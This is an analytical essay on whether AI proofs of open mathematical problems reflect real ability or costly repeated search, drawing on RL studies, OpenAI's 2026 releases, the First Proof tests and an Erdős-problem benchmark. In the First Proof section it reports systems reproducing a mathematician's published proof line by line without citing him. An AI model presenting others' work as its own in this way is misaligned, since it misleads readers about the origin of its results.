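Together the failed runs found four of the seven steps in full and at least part of each of the others. One failed run found all four by itself, so pooling the runs would have added almost nothing to what it had. The other three steps were completed only in the successful run, which found them all. A system that pooled the failed runs would apparently have had most of the solution, but this is weaker evidence for search than it seems, because one run had already got almost as far alone.

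If the seven steps were independent, a run completing all of them would be a remarkable coincidence. Multiplying the completion rates for each step across all eleven runs puts the chance at about one in 93,000. More likely, the later steps become much easier once the model has identified the kind of objects involved. In that case, the extra attempts gave the model more chances to reach one central insight, after which it could do the rest.

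Naskręcki also found that the model judged its own work poorly. In the successful run, it called its answer "our best guess". In three failed runs, it estimated the answer from small cases and came out 6.4% to 6.8% too high each time, a shared error that more runs of the same kind would not have corrected. These findings come from one problem, and Naskręcki produced the analysis with help from a language model. One success in eleven runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.2% to 41%.

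### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Even if most of a long proof has to come from the model, a defender of the search view can argue that the model's skill is the result of a search the developer ran earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and a program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. RL may only raise the probability of solutions that the base model, the model before this stage, could already produce. An RL-trained model would then find in one attempt what its base model finds in several hundred.

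The debate took its present form in 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. A base model could solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version could. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school word problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

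MATH-Beyond reported similar results. Four RL-trained models solved between 5% and 21% of the problems that their base models had failed 1,024 times. Two distilled models solved 59% and 66%, but the comparison is loose because their base models and training were different. Even the lower figures may overstate what RL added. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024, so the base models would probably have solved some of these problems with another 1,024 attempts.

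Several papers from 2026 support the view that RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from, and divided the gains into three parts:

- finishing before the tokens run out
- being right more often after finishing
- solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time

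The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, 3.5% still fit that description after Yang drew more samples or read the solutions. Extra tokens could also replace much of the training. On problems where RL helped most at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the RL-trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. The starting models reached 80% with about 64,000 tokens.

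A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used 29 school problems that a model got right only after RL. The base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary RL has trouble going further. It compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from problems that are beyond it. In their tests, ordinary RL lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average. When they added a few worked solutions from a teacher model to problems at the edge of the model's range, the share rose to 9.8 points above the base model's. This extended what the model could solve, but the new material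 came from the teacher.

Other results from 2026 are harder to explain as RL making existing solutions more likely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time, so they knew everything it had learned and could check every step it took. Before RL, the model solved nothing on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rules into valid shortcuts that were never in its training data. These levels were hard because the ordinary solution did not fit within 256 tokens, so the model had learned a shorter route. But mathematicians do much the same when they turn a long argument into a lemma and then use it in one line.

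Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which had to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model solved 27 of 40 circuits at the easiest level that required shortcuts and 4 of 40 at the hardest. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated or required during training.

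Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed:

- In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model that writes formal specifications for programs solved 96.3% of problems after RL. The model it started from solved 85.7% with 256 attempts. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the reverse happened once. The gap was still narrowing as the number of attempts grew.
- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a different training objective. The resulting model solved three problems from a 2025 mathematics competition that neither the base model nor a model trained with standard RL had solved.
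- Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that RL increased the number of questions an agent could answer when one search depended on the result of another. The agent answered 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 before RL. It gained five and lost one, which could easily be chance.

Researchers who look inside the models also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that its internal signals for mistakes in reasoning became no sharper. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end.

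Part of the disagreement is about when to say that a model can't solve a problem. Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 failures in a row. Under this cutoff, RL can create new abilities by improving single steps. If each of five steps goes from 30% to 70%, success on the whole chain goes from 0.2% to 17%, which moves the problem from "impossible" to "feasible". By the same standard, GPT-5.5 Pro would be unable to solve the open problems in Rybin's estimate, although at 0.4% per attempt, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Whether RL adds ability or saves attempts depends here on the choice of cutoff.

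With ordinary methods and ordinary mathematics problems, the evidence favors the view that RL mainly reduces the number of attempts a model needs. This supports the search view less than it seems to, because the gain from RL can be a small part of what a solution requires. A model that solves in one attempt what its base model solves once in 1,000 has gained about ten bits on that problem. In the 20-step example, more than 100 bits would still have to come from the base model. If the base model could already produce the solution, the ability was there before RL, which is close to what believers in latent capability say. It's also uncertain how far this carries over to the systems that solved famous problems, because the models in these studies were small, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and developers have published little about how they train their best models.

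### Whether AI only recombines known methods

A related argument is that a model learns from existing mathematics, so all its attempts are combinations of known methods. On this view, more money buys more combinations but never a new idea. After AI systems solved one of Erdős's problems with an argument close to earlier human work, the mathematician Terence Tao told the New York Times in January 2026 that it felt like "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test". Metz notes that AI systems went on to solve further problems, sometimes in more impressive ways.

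*The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore* gives a more careful version of the argument. Some problems can be solved by combining existing tools in the right way. The essay's example is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Mathematicians who studied the proof said that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools and was, in hindsight, a natural though difficult extension of a construction by Erdős. On other problems, the standard tools fall just short. These problems may need an idea that isn't in the training data, in which case no search through combinations of existing proofs would succeed.

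One reply is that finding the right combination of methods can be most of the work of proving a theorem. If a proof applies five of 10,000 known methods in a particular order, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Identifying the right one takes 66 bits of information, and a million blind attempts supply only 20 of them. A mathematician who regularly found such combinations would be considered talented, even though the methods were already known.

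The line between recombination and invention is also less clear than the argument requires. The shortcuts in the study by Abdulsalam and colleagues consisted entirely of known rules, yet they worked as new procedures, and the model extended one to a case it had never seen. Rybin goes further, saying that RL lets models move beyond human proof strategies, but he gives no example. In the same May 2026 note, he saw only minor signs that models come up with new ideas and definitions.

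The biggest weakness of the recombination argument is that it gives no way to tell in advance which problems need a new idea. Whenever AI solves a problem, a defender can reply that known methods turned out to be enough, so no solved problem can count against the argument. In a fair test, specialists would list, before any attempt, the open problems they think existing methods can't solve. Researchers would then check whether AI systems solve those much less often than other open problems.

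## What announcements of AI proofs leave out

A test like this needs a record of failures as well as successes, and developers rarely publish one. In his essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability was not gathered under controlled conditions. He lists four facts that developers often leave out: how many attempts they made, how much compute they used, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Without these facts, a correct proof fits all three views about equally well.

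### The four gaps

The number of attempts matters most for judging whether a success reflects latent ability or search. A model that solves a problem on its only attempt probably has a decent chance of solving it again, whereas one success in 10,000 attempts suggests a lucky find. If developers announce their successes but not their failures, this reporting bias can make the second case look like the first, even when every statement they make is true.

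When an announcement doesn't disclose how much compute was used, readers can't tell how success depends on compute. The compute used in the successful run would give them only one data point. To check whether success rises steadily with the budget, they would also need the results at smaller budgets, which on a hard problem will mostly be failures.

Human guidance can be hard to notice because a few words in a prompt can provide a lot of it. Someone who asks for a counterexample has already guessed that the conjecture is false, and someone who names a technique has ruled out most of the alternatives. If the developer doesn't publish the prompt, readers can't tell whether the model found the approach itself or got it from the prompt.

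Contamination means that the solution, or much of it, was in a model's training data or in material it could look up. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) points out that one of them, number 397, had already appeared as a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have worked out the proof afresh or recalled one it had seen, and the finished proof doesn't show which.

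### Forty successes from 4,000 problems or from 40

Suppose one developer gives a model 4,000 open problems and the model has a 1% chance of solving each. It will solve about 40. A second developer picks 40 open problems that its model can easily solve, and the model solves all of them. Both developers can truthfully announce that their model has solved 40 open problems, and Lean might confirm every proof. The table assumes that each attempt costs $200.

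| | 4,000 problems at 1% each | 40 problems within easy reach |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solutions announced | 40 | 40 |
| Failures left out | 3,960 | 0 |
| Chance of solving the next similar problem | 1% | nearly 100% |
| Total cost | $800,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost per solution, failures included | $20,000 | $200 |
| Solved again if the model retries the 40 | 0 or 1, most likely | nearly all |

If both developers report only the cost of their successful runs, both will report $200 per solution, which is a hundredth of the first developer's real cost.

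Publishing the number of failures would tell these two cases apart, but a success rate of 1%, like Rybin's estimate of 0.4%, could still mean either a slim chance on every problem or a reliable ability on a few easy ones. Running the model again on the 40 solved problems, without access to the published proofs, would help show which. If it had a 1% chance on each, there is a 67% chance that it would solve none of them, whereas if the problems were easy for it, it should solve nearly all of them. At $200 per attempt, this check would cost $8,000, much less than finding the original solutions.

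### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems, obtained using an internal, pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. They include a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which answered a central question in group theory, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about operator algebras. According to OpenAI, no one had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. Each result came with a Lean proof, so there is little doubt that the results are correct.

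OpenAI's estimate of roughly $2,000 is for the ten results together, or about $200 each. Willison took it to mean just under $2,000 per result, but OpenAI's wording supports the lower figure. It is unclear from that wording whether the total includes failed attempts at these ten problems. The estimate covers only the search for solutions. OpenAI gave no price for the later steps, in which people used the same model to write the manuscripts and the model translated the arguments into Lean.

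OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" and said that it regularly tests its models on open problems during development. It did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, as Willison noticed on the day of the release. If the model tried 20 problems at $200 each, each result cost $400, including failed attempts. If it tried 1,000, each result cost $20,000 and the success rate was 1%.

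The information about human guidance is also incomplete. OpenAI said that its system generated the mathematical arguments and that people helped with the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. It did not publish the prompts, but it did publish a model-written account of how the system reached each proof. The account may help a mathematician follow the argument, but readers still can't rule out that the prompt contained a useful hint.

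Contamination is also in dispute. Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. A literature search can't settle this, because it wouldn't find unpublished work. Settling it would require knowing what text had reached the model, and from whom.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's release of October 6 was much larger and filled part of the biggest gap by including the number of problems attempted. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts. OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count each group as one open problem and give most of the other figures in the table.

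| | October 2026 release |
|---|---:|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372, or about 9% of those posed |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those posed |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn within days | 3 |
| Proofs repaired within days | 14 |
| Results published with their prompts | 10 |

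The headline figure of 372 includes partial results. The model fully solved about 234 problems, and about 3,630 of the problems posed led to no published result.

Most of the successes didn't require much compute. OpenAI said most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed problems took as much compute as the successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved. The failed problems may well have taken more compute than the successful ones, since a model can stop early when it finds a proof, and the total would then be higher.

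The average also leaves out one of the most important results. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed, have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had proved such a bound for any number below 1. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours of compute.

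*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This is evidence that such results don't require thousands of cooperating agents or a person steering the run. But a developer can run the same prompt many times, and a single prompt can contain a decisive hint. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the 372 problems, and unless it picked those ten at random, they are weak evidence about the rest.

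Other details in Leech and colleagues' account suggest that the model's successes were not limited to easy or unusual problems. The 372 include 90 from a list of the 500 most important problems in mathematics, though AI systems drew up that ranking. Only 78 are counterexamples, where a search can succeed by finding one suitable object by chance. Most of the others are general proofs, which a blind search is much less likely to find.

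Correctness is a bigger concern here than in August, because more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof. The three withdrawn manuscripts had a sign error. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. He counts OSVerify among his group's systems and presents the case in a table of selected results, so it is also an announced success and can't be used to infer an error rate. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that even for the results with Lean proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements are easier to check than others. The one about zeta zeros is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

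The October release is much more informative about the model than the August one because it includes the number of problems posed. It still doesn't show whether the model had about a 9% chance of solving each problem or could reliably solve about 9% of them. OpenAI could find out by running the model on the solved problems again, as in the example of the 40 successes.

### First Proof, a controlled alternative

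Tao contrasts announcements like these with First Proof, a series of tests that mathematicians run using unpublished research problems. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) began the first round in February 2026 by publishing ten questions from their own research that they had already answered in about five pages or less. The answers had never appeared online or in a talk, and the group posted them only in encrypted form until the deadline about a week later. Contamination was therefore unlikely, but not impossible, because the group had tried the questions on commercial models beforehand. By its reading of the companies' terms, Google kept such data for three days and OpenAI for 30.

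The first round had no binding rules on human help and no formal grading. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company judged at least five of its ten answers likely to be correct, after initially counting a sixth that turned out to be wrong. Its model was still in training that week, and solved two problems at first and at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt's estimate that all the models combined solved "maybe eight" of the problems and also produced "thousands and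 thousands of pages of garbage".

For the second round, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further human input. It could use only publicly available models. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received the same general prompt for every problem, which asked for a complete and rigorous proof and gave no mathematical hints. The organizers then removed the systems' names from the solutions and had two or three of 30 expert referees review each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

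Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Jiang and colleagues caution that this combines the results of four systems, so it is not a score of 70% for any one of them. Taking the best of four systems is a mild form of the selection that distorts announcements, but the organizers also published the failures, so readers can correct for it.

*First Proof Second Batch* also reports the cost of failed attempts. The four systems together used about $9,100 of compute, an average of $1,300 for each of the seven problems. ProofCouncil, the harness built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, solved a problem in computability theory for $49. A list of only the solved problems and their costs would omit ProofCouncil's most expensive attempt, which used $951 of compute on a problem in metric geometry where no system made substantial progress.

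Keeping the solutions unpublished did not fully prevent contamination. The geometer Richard Schwartz adapted one problem from a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved and published, changing the setting so that no system could simply cite his result. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof into the new setting, and one followed parts of the proof line by line, down to the labels, without citing him. Schwartz had estimated that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Another system solved a problem about random differential equations with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. The three mathematicians who posed that problem had spent four to five weeks on it. Solutions to both problems passed, but the one about differential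 equations is much better evidence of original work.

In the third round, held in October, the organizers gave negative scores for wrong answers, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong answer. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in total and that ProofCouncil, now built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of the other three systems. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Anthropic's Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and gave no answer to five. Humanize, a harness built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

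| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | participants | organizers | organizers |
| Human input during the run | no enforced rules | none | none |
| Referees per solution | no formal grading | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Problems solved by some system | about 8, informally | 7 | 10 |
| Cost of OpenAI's model, all problems | not reported | $117 | $36 |
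| Cost of ProofCouncil | did not take part | $3,186 | $1,888 |

The third round offers evidence on both sides of the argument about search. Humanize used about $2,000 of compute, more than 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra, and every answer it submitted had major errors. More compute did not make up for a weaker model, at least in that harness and without a reliable checker. But MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra together with a second OpenAI model, also solved fewer problems than Astra did with a single prompt. ProofCouncil's two extra solutions, however, suggest that a good harness and more compute can improve on a strong model, though with ten problems a difference of two could also be chance.

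First Proof is a much better guide to success rates than any announcement, but it covers a narrow range of mathematics. The organizers chose problems that people had already solved with short proofs. Some of the questions began with "prove that", which told the systems that the statement was true. For a famous open problem, nobody knows whether the statement is true or whether a proof of reasonable length exists. The costs in First Proof are hundreds or thousands of dollars, so its results can't show what a system would gain from a budget of millions.

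### What one correct proof establishes

One could object that failures don't matter once an AI system has proved a theorem, because the proof shows that AI systems can prove such theorems, whether the developer announced 3,960 failures or none. The proof does refute the claim that no AI system could ever prove the theorem. It is also enough for a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, since a correct proof is valid however many attempts it took.

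The reply is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't specify what has been shown to be possible. Tao writes the claim about AI's mathematical ability as a template: *some* AI tools, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, will be able to do *some* research tasks in *some* fields, with *some* rate of success. One correct proof confirms this only for the circumstances of that run. If people supplied the main idea, the proof shows what the model can do when given that idea. If much of the argument was in the training data, the proof may show only that the model can recall and adapt it. If the run cost $5 million, the proof shows that $5 million was enough that time, but not that a smaller budget would have failed or that the same budget would succeed again.

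A single proof is least informative about the AI system's success rate. Suppose a developer names one problem in advance, makes one attempt and succeeds. If the true success rate were below 5%, this would happen less than one time in 20, so a rate that low is hard to believe. If the developer made 4,000 attempts and at least one succeeded, the same reasoning rules out only rates below about 0.0013%. When the developer doesn't give the number of attempts, the proof shows only that the rate is above zero.

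## Do repeated attempts succeed by luck? A test on 68 open Erdős problems

A success rate alone doesn't show whether a model solves a few problems reliably or every problem rarely. Rybin leaned towards the first explanation but wanted more experiments before deciding.

The answer matters a great deal to anyone who is thinking of spending more. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that one attempt at problem *i* succeeds. With *k* independent attempts at each problem, the expected number of problems solved is the sum of their pass@k values:

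expected solutions = sum over all problems of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

Suppose a model attempts 68 problems once each and solves two. If it would solve those two every time and has no chance with the rest, more attempts won't solve any more problems. If it instead has a 2/68 chance of solving each problem on every attempt, ten attempts at each should solve about 18 of them, and a hundred should solve about 65. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated attempts at each problem.

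### Bloom's list and the main run

The benchmark FrontierMath Erdős provides some evidence of this kind. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems. According to Epoch AI, the research organization behind the benchmark, the site lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered among the most difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

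Bloom had earlier criticized using his site to measure AI progress. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were simple modifications of known techniques. He estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five problems of the new list's caliber before August 2026.

The list reflects his taste. Seven entries concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Another problem asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. It appears three times, once for each possible answer (5, 6 or 7). One insight could settle several entries, so the 68 results are not fully independent.

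Each entry is a Lean statement, and the agent has to prove either the statement or its negation. In the main run, five models each had one attempt per problem, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, problem 74 for $218 and problem 126 for $247. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

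The score of 3% depends heavily on which problems are on the list. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier proof-search agent that settled 9 of 353 Erdős statements. That is a similar 2.5%, but nobody had selected those statements for difficulty or interest.

Astra's attempts also had a larger budget than planned. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the harness calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because it cost more than $300.

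The harness charged both models the same price per token, so Astra and Sol could use about the same number of tokens. This accidentally makes the comparison between them fairer. Astra solved three problems and Sol solved none.

The other four models probably weren't just unlucky. If each had a 50% chance of solving each of problems 74 and 126, all eight of their attempts would have failed only one time in 256. But each had only one attempt per problem, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a weaker model could catch up by trying many times.

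### Repeated attempts at the same problems

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the agent. The table combines these attempts with the main run.

| Problem | Subject | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 74 | Coloring graphs that are almost two-colorable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 61–100% |
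| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 47–100% |
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 10–90% |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 | 2–86% |
| 571 | Largest graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 | 2–86% |
| 56 others | Various | 0 of 172 | none | see below |

The ranges in the last column follow from the number of attempts. For any success rate below the range, the chance of at least as many successes as were observed is less than 1 in 20, and for any rate above it, the chance of that many or fewer is less than 1 in 20. The seven problems missing from the table apparently had only one attempt each, in the main run.

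A single success rate shared by all the problems would almost never produce this pattern. The table has 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7.3%. At that rate, six successes in six attempts would happen about one time in 7 million. The 14 successes would also have been spread over about 13 problems, most of them solved once, but they came from only five.

A shared success rate of 3%, with about three attempts per problem, predicts about six solved problems, close to the actual five. The number of problems solved is therefore consistent with a shared rate, and only the repeated successes on the same problems rule it out.

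So Astra can solve at least two of these problems fairly reliably. We can conclude less about the problems it never solved, because a few failures are weak evidence about any one of them. Even if Astra had a 63% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about one time in 20, so three failures don't rule out a success rate that high.

That can't be true of many of the 56 problems at once. If their average success rate, weighted by the number of attempts, were above 1.7%, all 172 attempts would fail less than one time in 20. Two problems with three attempts each and a success rate of 63% would both stay unsolved only about one time in 400, so at most one of the 56 is likely to have a rate that high.

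But the failures are also compatible with a low success rate on all of these problems. If Astra had a 0.4% chance of success on each attempt, all 172 attempts would fail about half the time.

Problems 548 and 571 could belong to either group. Each was solved in one of three attempts, which suggests a success rate of 33%, but that estimate leaves out the problems Astra never solved. Including those 63 problems, Astra succeeded twice in about 185 attempts, or roughly 1% of the time. It may have a 33% chance per attempt on these two problems and no chance on the other 63, or it may have a 1% chance on all 65 and have solved these two by luck. The table shows the expected number of solved problems in each case, assuming rates of 100% for problems 74 and 126 and 50% for problem 1.

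| Attempts per problem | 33% on problems 548 and 571, zero on the other 63 | 1% on all 65 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 44 |

The two cases are almost indistinguishable after three attempts per problem, about the number Astra had, but after a hundred they differ by about 39 solved problems. At about $550 per attempt, a hundred attempts at each of the 68 problems would cost roughly $3.7 million. Ten attempts at each would cost about a tenth of that and would already start to distinguish the two cases. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest a systematic study of this kind as future work.

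### What tenfold spending bought

The main run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much, and solved five. Counting failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

The $20,000 figure matches the intended limit of $300 per problem. Failed attempts actually used $545 to $572 each, which puts the cost of the main run at about $37,000. That run produced three solutions if problem 1 counts. On that basis, spending six times as much produced two more solutions, at roughly $92,000 each. With either cost estimate, additional solutions became much more expensive, as expected when the reliable successes come first.

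Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more produces more solutions, and the three extra solutions support this. But it matters whether the money paid for longer attempts or for more of them. The solution to Problem 548 cost $363, less than the failed attempt at it in the main run, so it did not depend on a larger budget. A new attempt was apparently enough, though a change to the agent may have helped. The solution to Problem 571 cost $617, more than the main run allowed for any attempt, so the larger budget may have been necessary there.

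The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of all spending. The rest went to attempts that solved nothing. If a developer reported only the cheapest success on each of the five solved problems, the average cost would be $317 per problem. With every attempt included, the average is about $44,000 per solved problem, nearly 140 times as much. Tao warns about this reporting bias.

### Whether repeated successes used the same argument

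Repeated successes with the same argument may depend on one idea that the model happens to find easily. If the arguments differ, the model has several solutions within reach, so a new attempt has more ways to succeed. After a quick first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, the four proofs of problem 126 also used three, and the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

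Problem 126 shows how different the arguments can be. It concerns any *n* natural numbers and the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair of them. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log *n*. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. One of Astra's proofs shows that it grows at least as fast as *n*^(1/8), another *n*^(1/3), and the strongest *n*^(1/2). All three are fairly short and use elementary methods, but they reach different bounds, so the model was not repeating one memorized proof.

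Problem 74 asks whether a graph can need infinitely many colors even though every finite part of it can be made two-colorable by deleting a few edges. Erdős and his coauthors suspected that such a graph exists, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grows with the size of the part. Astra disproved this by showing that three colors always suffice if the number grows slowly enough. *Almost-bipartite graphs with infinite chromatic number*, a page on a site about Erdős's graph problems, lists a $250 prize for the question, and Astra's cheapest disproof cost $47.

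Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of *n* positive integers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(*n*−1) form such a set, whose largest number is half of 2^*n*. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, and offered $500 for an answer (Hasratyan and Ruszinkó, *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*, 2026). The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 22%. Astra used linear algebra to show that the fraction can be made as small as one likes if the set is large enough. It reached the same argument after 27 hours in one attempt and 84 hours in another.

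Astra's solution to Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is an example of one that may depend on a single lucky idea. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and the conjecture is that a graph whose vertices have more than *k* − 2 neighbors on average contains every tree with *k* vertices. Astra's proof lists the vertices in every possible order and counts the neighbors of the first vertex in each list. Averaged over all the lists, this count equals the average number of neighbors in the graph. The difficult step is proving by induction that this average can't exceed *k* − 2 if the graph lacks even one tree with *k* vertices.

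*A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026), which simplifies Astra's proof, calls the argument "very ingenious and surprising". *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026) cites eight papers that had already explained, simplified or extended the proof. People were also making progress on the conjecture without AI. *The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026), an illustrated account of the proof, mentions a 4 September preprint that covers large trees and whose authors say they finished before Astra's proof became public.

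An attempt at such a short proof can make little partial progress, because it either finds the right quantity to count or doesn't. Astra succeeded in one of three attempts. This fits Naskręcki's eleven runs, where the later steps seemed to depend on one central insight. Luck can therefore matter a great deal on a particular problem even if the model solves some problems on the list far more reliably than others.

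### What counts as a failure

Some of the failures may come from the extra work of writing a proof in Lean, which varies widely between problems. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of that work came from a deep theorem that Lean's standard library did not yet contain. If one of the 68 problems requires a theorem like this, Astra's success rate on it could be close to zero even if the model found the argument every time.

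This may explain part of the gap between the problems that Astra solves reliably and those it never solves. Its arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, and its proof of problem 548 is short, so they were probably easier than most to write in Lean. But elementary arguments may also be easier to find. Mathematicians could separate the two explanations by checking the records of failed attempts for correct arguments that the model never formalized. The bound of 1.7% applies to finding a proof and formalizing it within the budget, so Astra's success rate at finding proofs alone could be higher.

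Some entries may also be impossible to prove or disprove, because a conjecture can be independent of Lean's axioms. More attempts at such an entry would not help, and failures would not be evidence of a lack of ability. The benchmark also gives no credit for useful partial results, such as a proof that one conjecture implies another famous one.

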